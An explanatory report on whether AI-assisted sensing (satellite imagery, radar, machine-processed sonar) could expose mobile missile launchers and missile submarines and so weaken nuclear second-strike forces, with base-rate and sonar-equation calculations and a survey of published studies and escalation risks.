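# AI detection of nuclear forces and AI systems shared by conventional and nuclear command

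## Hidden nuclear forces and the systems that watch and command them

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat deters only if an attacker expects some of those weapons to survive a first attack and expects somebody to be able to order their use. Weapons that meet both conditions form a state's second-strike force. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities. The most ambitious form is a disarming first strike, which destroys so much of the enemy's nuclear force that retaliation becomes impossible or tolerable to the attacker.

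Nobody has ever attempted a disarming first strike against a nuclear-armed state, but the fear of one shapes much of what such states buy. All nine (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel) keep modernising their arsenals, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, say that perhaps the most important reason is the wish for a secure second strike. They estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 4,012 deployed on missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

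AI may affect nuclear deterrence by helping an attacker find weapons that depend on hiding, and by becoming part of the systems leaders rely on to learn whether an attack is under way.

### How the weapons survive

Missile silos are reinforced shafts in the ground that anyone with satellite images can find. Their concrete offers some protection, and having many silos forces an attacker to use many warheads. That second protection is weaker than it looks, because many missiles now carry several warheads that separate and fly to different targets. According to Kristensen and Korda, one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos.

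The remaining defence is to fire before the enemy's warheads land, which most writers call launch on warning. American officials prefer "launch under attack", a name that Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, consider misleading because the missiles would leave before any warhead had exploded. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, examine the case of a Russian missile fired from Dombarovsky at the American silos around Minot, North Dakota. For all the silo missiles to escape, the president must give the order at least nine minutes before impact, which leaves about 14 minutes to decide once radar has confirmed the attack. A hypersonic glide vehicle would cut that to two minutes, because it flies lower and radar detects it later.

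Bombers, mobile launchers and missile submarines survive differently, because the attacker does not know where they are. Bombers normally sit at known airfields but can scatter to others in a crisis. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, can leave its garrison and keep moving. Missile submarines have by far the most room. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that American ones can roam almost 300 million square kilometres, roughly four-fifths of the world's ocean, and stay within range of targets in Russia. Britain's nuclear force currently consists only of submarines, with at least one always on patrol, so its assured second strike may at times depend on a single vessel.

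All three are most exposed before they leave base. An attacker who cannot follow a launcher through a forest may still notice the garrison preparing to move, and Fetter and Sankaran worry that this alone could create an apparent opportunity for a pre-emptive attack. States that store their warheads apart from their launchers face a further delay. China is thought to store the vast majority of its warheads separately, though it may have begun to put a few on missiles in peacetime.

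### From search to strike

To destroy a weapon whose location is unknown, an attacker must search an area with sensors, detect a possible target in the data, identify it as a launcher rather than a timber lorry, and track it until the strike hits. The target survives if any step fails, so a large improvement in one step may achieve little if another remains slow.

Machine learning helps with some steps in this sequence more than others. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) contrasts it with the rule-based AI that both superpowers built into their nuclear systems during the cold war. In a rule-based program, engineers specify when an infrared reading counts as a missile launch. The program is predictable, but they have to revise the rules whenever circumstances change. A machine-learning model instead learns statistical patterns from many examples and applies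 them to new data. Such models are good at recognising acoustic or electromagnetic signatures and objects in images, and at merging data from different sensors.

Detection and identification call for those skills, so these two steps stand to gain the most. Satellites produce far more imagery than analysts can look at, and a model can sort it much faster. Tracking also benefits somewhat, since the attacker has to combine scattered sightings from several sensors into one path.

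AI brings smaller gains at the two ends, search and strike. Search depends on how many sensors there are and what they can see. Software can help by choosing where to point a camera next, but it cannot make an ordinary camera see the ground through thick cloud. In a strike, long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher that drives off at 60 kilometres an hour is 30 kilometres away after half an hour. The attacker must then either use enough nuclear explosions to cover the whole area the launcher could have reached, or send new coordinates to a missile in flight. Fetter and Sankaran note that the United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could interfere with them. AI might improve guidance, but the missile would first need a receiver and a warhead able to steer.

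### Why most alerts can be false

Two rates describe a detector's performance. Its detection probability is the share of real targets that trigger an alert, and the targets it misses are false negatives. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that trigger an alert, each of which is a false positive. Judging how far to trust an alert also requires the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects examined.

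In a hypothetical example, a country has 100 mobile launchers among 1,000,000 truck-sized objects. A classifier detects 99% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other objects.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 other objects | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The classifier produces about 1,099 alerts, and 99 of them are right. That is 9%. With *d* for the detection probability, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the general rule is

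$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When *b* is tiny, the share of alerts that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise the share of correct alerts to about half.

For the same 0.01% rate, Fetter and Sankaran give a higher figure of about 100 false targets for every true one. The two results are consistent because theirs implies roughly a million other vehicles for each launcher, while the invented country has ten thousand. The number of other vehicles per launcher therefore matters as much as the quality of the algorithm, and it depends on how far the attacker can narrow the search beforehand, for instance to the roads around known garrisons.

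If a second sensor with the same two rates examined the 1,099 alerts, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, about 98 launchers and one truck would remain. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a truck that resembles a launcher in one image will probably resemble it in the next, and decoys are designed to fool every sensor pointed at them. The launchers may also have moved between the two looks.

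Missed launchers also matter for a disarming strike. Even at 99% detection, the chance of finding all 100 launchers is only about 37%, if misses are independent. A surviving launcher is acceptable to an attacker who only wants to reduce the damage from retaliation, but not to one who needs to prevent retaliation altogether.

The same base-rate problem affects early warning, the detection of missile launches and the assessment of what they mean. No state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm of one has been false. In 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko wrongly indicated incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to report the alarm as an attack. Su and colleagues point out that nuclear crises are also so rare that a machine-learning system would have little history to learn from. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce false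 alarms but increase the risk of missing a real attack. Su and colleagues think the fear of missing a stealthy or very fast strike pushes states towards more automation.

### Nuclear command systems

A missile that survives an attack deters nobody if no order can reach it. The nuclear command system, or NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The American definition covers five functions: awareness of the situation, planning, decision making, directing the forces once a decision is made, and managing them day to day. In Chinese usage, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. Comparisons by outsiders also need care because the public record is uneven. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures,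 Norms and Systems* reports that China and India have released little official information on how their command systems work, whereas the American government has published a great deal.

Much of the American equipment is in space. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile within the first minutes of flight. Other satellites carry orders to submarines and mobile command posts, supply positions for navigation, and detect nuclear explosions so that commanders can judge what has been hit. Ground radars then search for the warheads. Fetter and Sankaran describe a rule in American doctrine that silo missiles may launch under attack only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault that causes an error in one is unlikely to cause the same error in the other. The radar check is therefore like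 the second look in the truck example, with good reason to treat the errors as independent. It is not publicly known whether Russia applies the same rule.

Countries also differ in who can order the use of nuclear weapons. In France, Russia and the United States, one person decides, while China may require the consent of a collective body.

The command system is itself a counterforce target. An attacker who cannot locate every submarine might try to cut the links to all of them. In theory, a cyberattack on the command system could disable submarines, silos and bombers together. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that this would tempt a state into war, because nobody can test such an attack on the real system in peacetime.

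### Entanglement and the kinds of escalation

Many of these sensors and links are dual-role systems, meaning they serve both conventional and nuclear missions. American early-warning satellites, for example, also detect conventional missiles and can trigger missile defences against them. Some weapons are dual-role too. Kristensen and Korda count five states (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) with missiles in service that can carry either kind of warhead, and seven with aircraft that can. One reason is that a single missile for both jobs can be cheaper than two separate ones.

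Entanglement means links between conventional and nuclear forces that let a conventional act threaten nuclear forces, or appear to. A state under fire from a dual-role missile cannot tell from its flight whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. A state that bombs such missiles in a conventional war may destroy part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent, intentionally or not. Keeping conventional and nuclear weapons at the same base has the same effect, even when the weapons are distinct. In 2018, James Acton, a nuclear-policy scholar, extended the argument to command systems, whose vulnerability he thought could lead to a nuclear war that neither side had planned.

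Such a war would be a case of inadvertent escalation, one of three kinds that SIPRI distinguishes in a 2025 paper on military AI. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, as when a government convinced that a nuclear attack is coming decides to strike first. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that the act will cross the other side's threshold. It is accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. In practice the categories overlap. A leader who fires in response to a false alarm intends to fire, but the decision results from an earlier mistake by a sensor or in the interpretation of its data.

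Better detection of hidden forces mainly threatens the first kind of restraint, the calculation that striking first would bring no advantage. Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. Su and colleagues use a wider definition, which also requires that no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear force. The wider definition is more useful here because a state that fears for its hidden launchers can respond years before any crisis, by buying more launchers or adopting launch on warning. SIPRI thinks that worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous, is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. Such worry can lead to a build-up even if the weapons would not have worked.

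### Where AI enters

SIPRI's 2025 paper identifies three places where AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. The most obvious is the nuclear command system, which covers early detection of threats, targeting and decisions on nuclear use. Secrecy makes it hard to establish how much AI is used there now. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many such systems, and that it is commonly assumed to do mainly supporting work: predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces.

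Delivery vehicles come next. The standard example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

The remaining place is all military systems with no nuclear role. SIPRI concentrates on two groups of these. The first is decision-support systems, which are software that organises information, predicts events or recommends actions to a commander. The second is conventional weapons and sensors with counterforce potential, including those that could find and hit mobile launchers.

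Events in May 2025 suggest how this could happen. India struck Pakistani air bases with BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles. The missiles carried conventional warheads and, according to a Pakistani research centre cited by Su and colleagues, used AI for guidance and target recognition. One strike was aimed at the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. The claims about AI and the time available both come from the Pakistani side, and time was short more because of the missile's speed and the short distance than because of any AI on board. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, though they define this differently. Those promises concern the launch decision and do not limit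 the use of AI in conventionally armed missiles like this one.

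## Detecting missile submarines with machine-processed sonar

Light and radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, while sound can carry for tens or hundreds of kilometres, so navies look for submarines mainly with sonar. A passive sonar is a set of underwater microphones, or hydrophones, that picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits nothing, so the submarine's crew cannot tell that anyone is listening. An active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, which works even against a silent target. But the crew can normally hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect its echo, which gives them time to steer away.

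During the cold war, American attack submarines, which carry no ballistic missiles, could follow Soviet missile submarines on patrol using passive sonar. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites David Jeremiah, a former commander of the American Pacific fleet, who recalled that the navy knew exactly where the Soviet boats were, in port or at sea. Going to sea has therefore not always been enough to protect a missile submarine. Submarines have since become so quiet, even at close range, that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI matters here if it can recover some of the lost detection range.

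### The passive sonar equation

Engineers work out whether a passive sonar will detect a submarine by adding and subtracting quantities in decibels (dB). The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 dB means ten times the power, and 6 dB means about four times.

$$\text{signal excess} = SL - TL - (NL - AG) - DT$$

Detection becomes likely once the signal excess rises above zero.

| Term | Meaning | What changes it |
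|---|---|---|
| Source level (SL) | Noise the submarine gives off | Quieter machinery, lower speed |
| Transmission loss (TL) | Sound lost on the way to the sensor | Distance, temperature, depth, seabed |
| Noise level (NL) | Background noise at the sensor | Shipping, weather, marine life |
| Array gain (AG) | Advantage from combining many hydrophones | Mainly the length of the array |
| Detection threshold (DT) | Signal-to-noise ratio needed to declare a detection | Signal processing, listening time, tolerance for false alarms |

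AI signal processing mainly affects the detection threshold. It cannot change how much noise a submarine makes or how noisy the sea around it is. Software can raise the array gain somewhat by combining the hydrophone signals better, but a much larger gain requires a longer array, which must be towed or laid on the seabed.

Operators can always lower the detection threshold by accepting more false alarms, but this doesn't improve the sonar. AI helps only if it separates submarines from background noise better at the same false-alarm rate, for example by recognising a faint combination of machinery tones that a simpler detector would miss.

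Listening for longer also lowers the threshold, but slowly. For a conventional detector that measures sound energy, quadrupling the listening time lowers the threshold by about 3 dB, so a 6 dB reduction takes 16 times as long. A sonar that needed five minutes would then need 80, and a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour would travel 12 kilometres in that time. Stefanick adds that sound transmission in the ocean fluctuates at random, which limits the gains from longer listening or a longer array. He expects new processing techniques to improve detection, but probably not enough to offset quieter submarines.

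### What 6 decibels would buy

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI lowered the threshold by 6 dB. In deep open water, sound spreads out roughly like a growing sphere, and the loss increases with distance *r* as

$$TL = 20\log_{10} r$$

Doubling the distance adds 20 log₁₀ 2, or about 6 dB, of spreading loss. The gain therefore doubles the detection range and quadruples the area that one sensor covers. With a range of 2 kilometres, a sensor covers about 12.6 square kilometres, so monitoring 10 million square kilometres takes about 800,000 sensors. Doubling the range to 4 kilometres reduces that to about 200,000.

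That is a large reduction, but it still leaves an impractical number of sensors. The true totals would be higher, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. The area to watch is also larger. Stefanick puts the patrol area of American missile submarines at tens of millions of square kilometres. The same 6 dB would extend the range of active sonar by only about 40%, because its sound travels out and back, so the loss rises twice as fast with distance.

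Sonar conditions in the ocean vary by far more than 6 dB. Stefanick gives examples from waters where Chinese and Russian missile submarines probably patrol. East of Hainan, a small change of direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. In the deep central South China Sea, background noise differs between winter and summer by a factor of up to 100, or 20 dB. In the Barents Sea, growing ship traffic has lately raised the noise by about 10 dB a decade, which would cancel a 6 dB gain in six years. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a study of how sound travels in a changing ocean, projects that warming will shorten detection ranges in most of the areas it covers. This variation is a particular problem for machine learning, because a model trained on one season's recordings may do badly in the next.

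A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American sensors could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. Broadband processing measures noise across a wide range of frequencies, while narrowband processing detects the steady tones of rotating machinery.

| Sensor and processing | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
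|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Array towed by a ship, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large seabed array, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Large seabed array, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

A captain can often shorten the detection range more by slowing down than a 6 dB gain would lengthen it. The estimates also show that straits are much easier to watch than oceans. Five seabed arrays in a row would span the strait at a detection range of 30 kilometres, and 25 would span it at 5 kilometres. Chinese submarines have to use passages like this one to reach the open Pacific, while American missile submarines have direct access to the open ocean.

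### From one detection to a lasting track

A single detection shows an attacker where a submarine was. To threaten it over days or weeks, the attacker has to keep finding it, and false alarms hinder the attacker most during this tracking.

If each of the 200,000 sensors in the example checked for a submarine once a minute, the network would make 12 million checks an hour. Even if only one check in a million gave a false alarm, there would be about 290 false alarms a day, against a few dozen real submarines at most. Software can discard some of them by testing whether successive contacts fit the path of a moving vessel. But random contacts sometimes fit such a path too, and Stefanick warns that the resulting false tracks can multiply quickly and look just like true ones. Above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking algorithm can fail even with unlimited computing power.

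A mobile hunter avoids the need for a huge network but has to search. Stefanick uses a simple model in which the sensor never fails within its range and the submarine moves about at random, unaware of the hunter. If *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once, the standard formula for the chance of having found the submarine after time *t* is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

One full sweep, which takes time *T*, gives only a 63% chance of detecting the submarine, because it may have moved into water that the hunter had already checked. Reaching 95% takes three times as long, and 99% more than four times as long. AI that doubled the detection range would halve *T* at the same speed, but the probability would still never reach 100%.

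Once the hunter has found the submarine, passive sonar shows its direction but reveals little about its distance. To work out the distance, the hunter must manoeuvre and compare bearings, which requires being quieter than the target or able to move faster without giving itself away. American submarines had those advantages over Soviet ones. Stefanick thinks American submarines are very unlikely to regain them against Russia and China.

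Underwater drones are the usual answer to this problem. *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, a briefing from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that mobile sensors combined with smarter data processing are making submarines increasingly vulnerable. Stefanick calculated what it would take to follow a submarine across the open ocean. No drone has the energy to follow it for a whole patrol, so each would have to hand over to another, wherever the submarine was. If drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, the attacker would need one every 10 kilometres across the patrol area, or about 100,000 for 10 million square kilometres, plus more in transit or under repair. A longer-lasting battery would not reduce the number needed on patrol, which depends on how far the drones can signal. A signal strong enough to carry 10 kilometres would probably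 alert the submarine's crew.

The attacker can skip the search by waiting outside the submarine's port and following it from there. This worked in the cold war and remains the obvious exception to the attacker's poor odds. The defender's best reply is to detect and harass the waiting hunters, and Stefanick thinks new sensors make this increasingly feasible.

### Sanchez's survey of the technologies

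In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examines the technologies that analysts most often name as threats to missile submarines. He concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, that its advances are evolutionary, and that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. He gives his reasons for dismissing the other technologies in an abstract for a talk on the same research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a missile submarine).

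In his view, quantum sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection. Stefanick's figures for magnetic sensors help explain why. A submarine distorts the earth's magnetic field, and existing instruments can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. Some people claim that quantum magnetometers could detect it from 6 kilometres, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so it is 216 times weaker there than at one kilometre. A sensor sensitive enough to detect it would also react to many other things, and decoys could easily fool it.

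Sanchez makes the same objection to advanced acoustic sensors. The sonar equation, which has no term for hydrophone sensitivity, may explain why. Once a hydrophone can pick up the ocean's background noise, a more sensitive one picks up more of that noise along with more of the submarine's sound.

Space-based sensors, by contrast, fail because they would need technical advances far beyond what now looks plausible. Radar satellites can see through cloud and can sometimes detect the pattern a submarine's wake leaves on the surface. This pattern is much harder to detect when the submarine is deep or slow or the wind is strong, and missile submarines on patrol are usually deep and slow.

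Lidar, which measures the reflections of laser pulses, has attracted attention because of Guanlan, a Chinese ocean-science satellite project whose designers wrote of a "transparent ocean". Stefanick estimates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to put three on a submarine ten metres wide. At one joule per pulse, lighting a single line of spots along the satellite's path would take a 2-kilowatt laser. On the same assumptions, sweeping a strip 10 kilometres wide with lines ten metres apart would take a thousand such lasers, or 2 megawatts in total. The beam would also be blocked by cloud, which covers between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

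Sanchez judged the use of AI in passive sonar by what the unclassified literature has demonstrated. This is a real limitation, because navies keep their best recordings of submarines secret and a model trained on those recordings might do better. However, an unpublished algorithm would still be subject to the same ocean conditions and the rest of the sonar equation. Sanchez finds no meaningful near-term threat to fleets that are survivable today, which is less reassuring for a country whose submarines are still fairly loud.

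### Home waters and countermeasures

China's ability to hide its missile submarines is in doubt. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's Jin-class missile submarines were easier to detect than Russian Akula-class attack submarines, which were about as detectable as an older American class. Later versions of the Jin class are probably quieter. Stefanick quotes a retired American naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the navy could not count on finding the Chinese submarines once a crisis began. Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones.

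Besides relying on quietness, Russia and China operate their missile submarines in bastions, which are protected waters near their own coasts. Russia probably uses the Barents, Kara and Okhotsk seas, and China the South China and Yellow seas. A bastion is easier to search than an ocean because it is much smaller, but the hunter has to work within reach of hostile aircraft, ships and mines.

Stefanick mainly argues that new sensors help the defender of such waters more than the intruder. The defender can lay cables, recharge drones and repair equipment close to home. It can also use active sonar freely because it doesn't need to hide. It can place silent receivers away from the sound source, so that the intruder hears the pulse without learning where the receivers are. An intruding submarine has to stay quiet and rely on passive sonar.

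Probability theory makes the contest easy to describe. Suppose the defender's sensors find the intruder at an average rate *a*, and the intruder finds the missile submarine at an average rate *b*. The chance that the defender succeeds first is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If *a* is three times *b*, that chance is 75%. AI that doubled only the intruder's rate would cut it to 60%, but AI that doubled both rates would leave it at 75%. The defender can then raise *a* by adding sensors, which are much cheaper than a nuclear-powered attack submarine. An intruder that has already found its target can still be detected, because the missile submarine can lead it past the defender's sensors, a tactic CIA analysts called "delousing".

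Decoys widen the defender's advantage. A decoy can play a looped recording of a real missile submarine. Shallow water strips out the high frequencies that would help expose the fake, so from a distance the two may sound alike. This is a particular problem for machine learning, because a classifier trained on recordings of a submarine could easily classify a replayed recording as a real submarine. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a large underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres, though nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works.

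Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Much of his argument depends on a war being long, because every extra week of searching gives the defender more chances to find the hunter or cut its communications. The argument is weaker for a sudden attack on submarines that hunters have already followed from port.

### The case for transparent oceans

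Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Transparent Oceans?*, a study for the Australian National University. They judged that the oceans were at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors could detect large foreign objects such as submarines in the water.

They imagined a dense mesh of satellites, aircraft, ships, drones and seabed instruments, all feeding data into a detailed computer model of the ocean. They avoided relying on any one sensor because they think nobody can predict technology in detail more than about a decade ahead. The mesh would search for sound, magnetic and gravitational effects, wakes, heat and light, radiation, and chemical and biological traces. A submarine can suppress its noise, but it still has mass, contains steel and has to push water aside. This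 is a serious reply to anyone who rejects the sensors one at a time, because several weak traces in the same place could add up to a detection even if none would count as one alone.

The numbers came from a workshop in 2019. The team listed relevant developments, such as progress in batteries, drones and underwater communication, and gave each an initial probability of 50%. They then judged how strongly these developments would affect one another. They put the chance of transparent oceans at 90% if a state built the whole mesh, and the chance that the oceans would stay opaque at 75% if countermeasures advanced far enough for submarines to avoid detection. Software called Intelfuze, designed for intelligence analysts, combined these judgements with evidence from published sources. Allowing for progress in countermeasures lowered the estimated likelihood of transparent oceans only from "very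 likely" to "likely".

The result depends heavily on the team's judgements, which gave 90% to fields that had advanced quickly in recent decades and 75% to those that had advanced steadily. The model doesn't require sensors to reach any particular range or account for the cost of the mesh. The study also leaves a large gap between detecting a submarine and tracking a whole fleet. Its advantage over Sanchez's and Stefanick's work is that it looks further ahead, since order-of-magnitude estimates of known technologies cannot rule out a discovery in the 2040s. But a year earlier, in the same university project, the naval historian Norman Friedman had concluded that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

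Others expect transparency much sooner. The engineer David Stupples makes this forecast in The Conversation's *AI, Drone Ships, and New Sensors Could Leave Submarines with Few Places* (2025). According to a summary in Asia Times, he argues that AI could merge data from many sources, work without breaks and learn to predict where submarines will go. He thinks this could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies in the early 20th century. Prediction is the most interesting part of his argument because it would shrink the area to search, which would mean fewer sensors and fewer false alarms. Attack submarines that keep returning to the same straits and ports may well be predictable, but a missile submarine doesn't need to follow a pattern, and its captain can choose a course at random. The comparison with radar is also optimistic, since aircraft stand out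 against an almost empty sky and radio waves travel easily through air.

China is the country most often said to be building such a network. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a congressional commission that China was part-way through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the cold war. According to Asia Times, China's "Transparent Ocean" programme combines satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders and seabed sensors with a central data hub. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* reports that AUKUS, the partnership between America, Britain and Australia, is looking to AI and quantum sensing to hunt for Chinese submarines.

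According to a Chinese claim, an AI-supported system could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. The claim appears to come from an August 2025 paper in the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. National Security Journal attributes the research to Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, and says it describes AI that makes decisions in real time to detect and track even very quiet submarines. Given the institute's speciality, the figure might refer to a hunt by helicopters, which usually search a small area where a submarine is already suspected. A 5% chance of escaping such a hunt would be weak evidence about the chance of being found in an ocean.

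Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal responded to the claim for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. According to Asia Times, they argue that a survival rate of 5% would require several layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a great deal of data on the target submarines' sounds. China has worked for years on an "Undersea Great Wall" of overlapping sensors in places such as the South China Sea, but they see no proof that it has developed and tested the sensors, processing and communications far enough to achieve such results. They also suggest that the state may have approved the Chinese articles, which they read as a message that China means to keep enemy submarines out of its nearby waters.

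That reading fits Stefanick's argument well. Even if the claim were true, it would mainly concern intruders in waters that China can fill with sensors. The submarines at risk would be mostly American attack submarines, since American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away. The physics supports Sanchez and Stefanick for the next two decades, at least for quiet submarines in the open ocean, but no comparable evidence settles the question for the 2050s.

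### Attack submarines in the same waters

A conventional war could endanger missile submarines even if nobody set out to hunt them. In a war over Taiwan, American attack submarines would have strong reasons to enter China's bastions. Asia Times cites a simulated invasion in which four American attack submarines and one cruise-missile submarine sank 53 enemy ships in two weeks. The American submarines would also look for Chinese attack submarines, some of which might be guarding missile submarines nearby.

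The simplest danger is that a commander mistakes a missile submarine for an attack submarine and attacks it. A commander who hears a faint submarine must identify its type mostly from its tones, and Stefanick notes that busy shipping in the South China Sea can make the two types harder to tell apart. Waiting for a clearer signal gives the other submarine time to fire first. Better AI classification could reduce such mistakes, but only if the commander wanted to spare missile submarines and the model had learned from good recordings of both types.

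An attack can also expose missile submarines without hitting any of them. The air defences, seabed sensors and patrol ships that protect a bastion are legitimate targets in a conventional war, and some of them also defend the coast. If American forces destroyed them to protect their own ships, China would see its missile submarines lose their protection.

Chinese leaders could not easily tell such an operation from a deliberate hunt for their missile submarines, and American statements give them little reason to assume that it isn't one. The US Navy's 1986 Maritime Strategy openly called for attacks on Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. The United States no longer emphasises this in its public strategy, but in 2018 the head of its Pacific Command told Congress that an armed Jin-class submarine would give China a capability "that must be countered". He did not say whether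 he meant sinking the submarines or shooting down their missiles. The United States has fewer attack submarines for such a hunt than it once did, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in its Atlantic and Pacific fleets in 1985.

Asia Times describes how this could lead to nuclear use. China may at times have only one missile submarine on patrol, and losing it, or merely losing contact with it, would remove the sea-based part of the deterrent. If Chinese leaders believed American forces were closing in on the submarine, they might feel they had to fire its missiles or lose them. If the American captain had been looking for an attack submarine, this escalation would be inadvertent. AI that improves the hunt for attack submarines makes the problem worse, because the same sonar and software will also find more missile submarines, and China cannot inspect the software to learn which kind the Americans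 are looking for. David Logan, a specialist on Chinese nuclear forces whom Stefanick cites, therefore suggests that the United States might have to limit its submarine hunting and accept some loss of conventional advantage.

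## Finding mobile missile launchers from satellites and drones

Submarine hunters depend on sound because seawater blocks almost everything else. Sensors are far better on land, where light and radio waves reach a satellite with little loss. A mobile launcher is still hard to find because it is one large lorry among many in the country, can stay under a roof most of the time, and can drive away once it comes out.

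### What the sensors detect

| Sensor | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | A picture that people can easily interpret | Needs daylight and clear sky |
| Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) | A radar image, by day or night and through cloud | Has traditionally worked badly on moving vehicles |
| Moving-target radar (GMTI) | The position and speed of moving vehicles | Loses a vehicle that stops |
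| Radio receivers | The location of a transmitter | Useless if the crew stays silent |

Commercial imaging satellites trade sharpness for coverage. Planet, an American company, has more than 150 small satellites that photograph the whole earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. At that resolution, a launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide would fill about five pixels by one and could be almost any large vehicle. Planet's 21 SkySat satellites have a resolution of half a metre, so the same launcher would fill about 40 pixels by six, but they return to a chosen place only about six times a day. All of these satellites need daylight and few clouds. Fetter and Sankaran say those conditions exist over land about 30% of the time. Using weather records for 2021, they found that four American submarine and bomber bases were all visible at once for less than 1% of the year.

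Radar works in the dark because it supplies its own illumination. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to simulate a much larger antenna, which gives a sharp image. Ground moving target indication (GMTI) uses the Doppler effect to detect a moving lorry, whose motion slightly changes the frequency of its echo compared with the ground around it. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than the lorry's does. Even so, Canada's civilian satellite RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving at 8 kilometres an hour.

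An attacker needs both moving-target radar and imaging radar, because a launcher that parks among lorries disappears from the moving-target display and somebody has to find it again in an image of the parked vehicles.

Tracking mobile launchers across a large country by satellite used to be too expensive. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of 21 military radar satellites for this purpose. Building and operating them for 20 years would have cost $66–95 billion, and they could have imaged a given place at 1-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have required 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

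Small radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, but each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground as one of the satellites in the 2007 study. A hundred of them would cost $0.5–1 billion and scan about as much ground as one large satellite, so on these figures the price of scanning has at most halved, before inflation. A hundred satellites also pass overhead much more often than one, which is the bigger change. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands could keep the earth's surface under persistent watch.

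### How far a launcher can go between sightings

Frequent passes matter because every sighting goes out of date. If a launcher can drive at speed *v*, then after time *t* it may be anywhere within a circle of area

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

At 40 kilometres an hour, the circle grows as follows.

| Time since last sighting | Greatest distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² |
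| 24 minutes | 16 km | 800 km² |
| 45 minutes | 30 km | 2,800 km² |
| 4 hours | 160 km | 80,000 km² |

The area a launcher could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen, so waiting nine times as long makes the area 81 times larger. Six SkySat visits a day leave an average gap of four hours. Planet hopes to reach 30 visits a day, which would still leave an average gap of 48 minutes.

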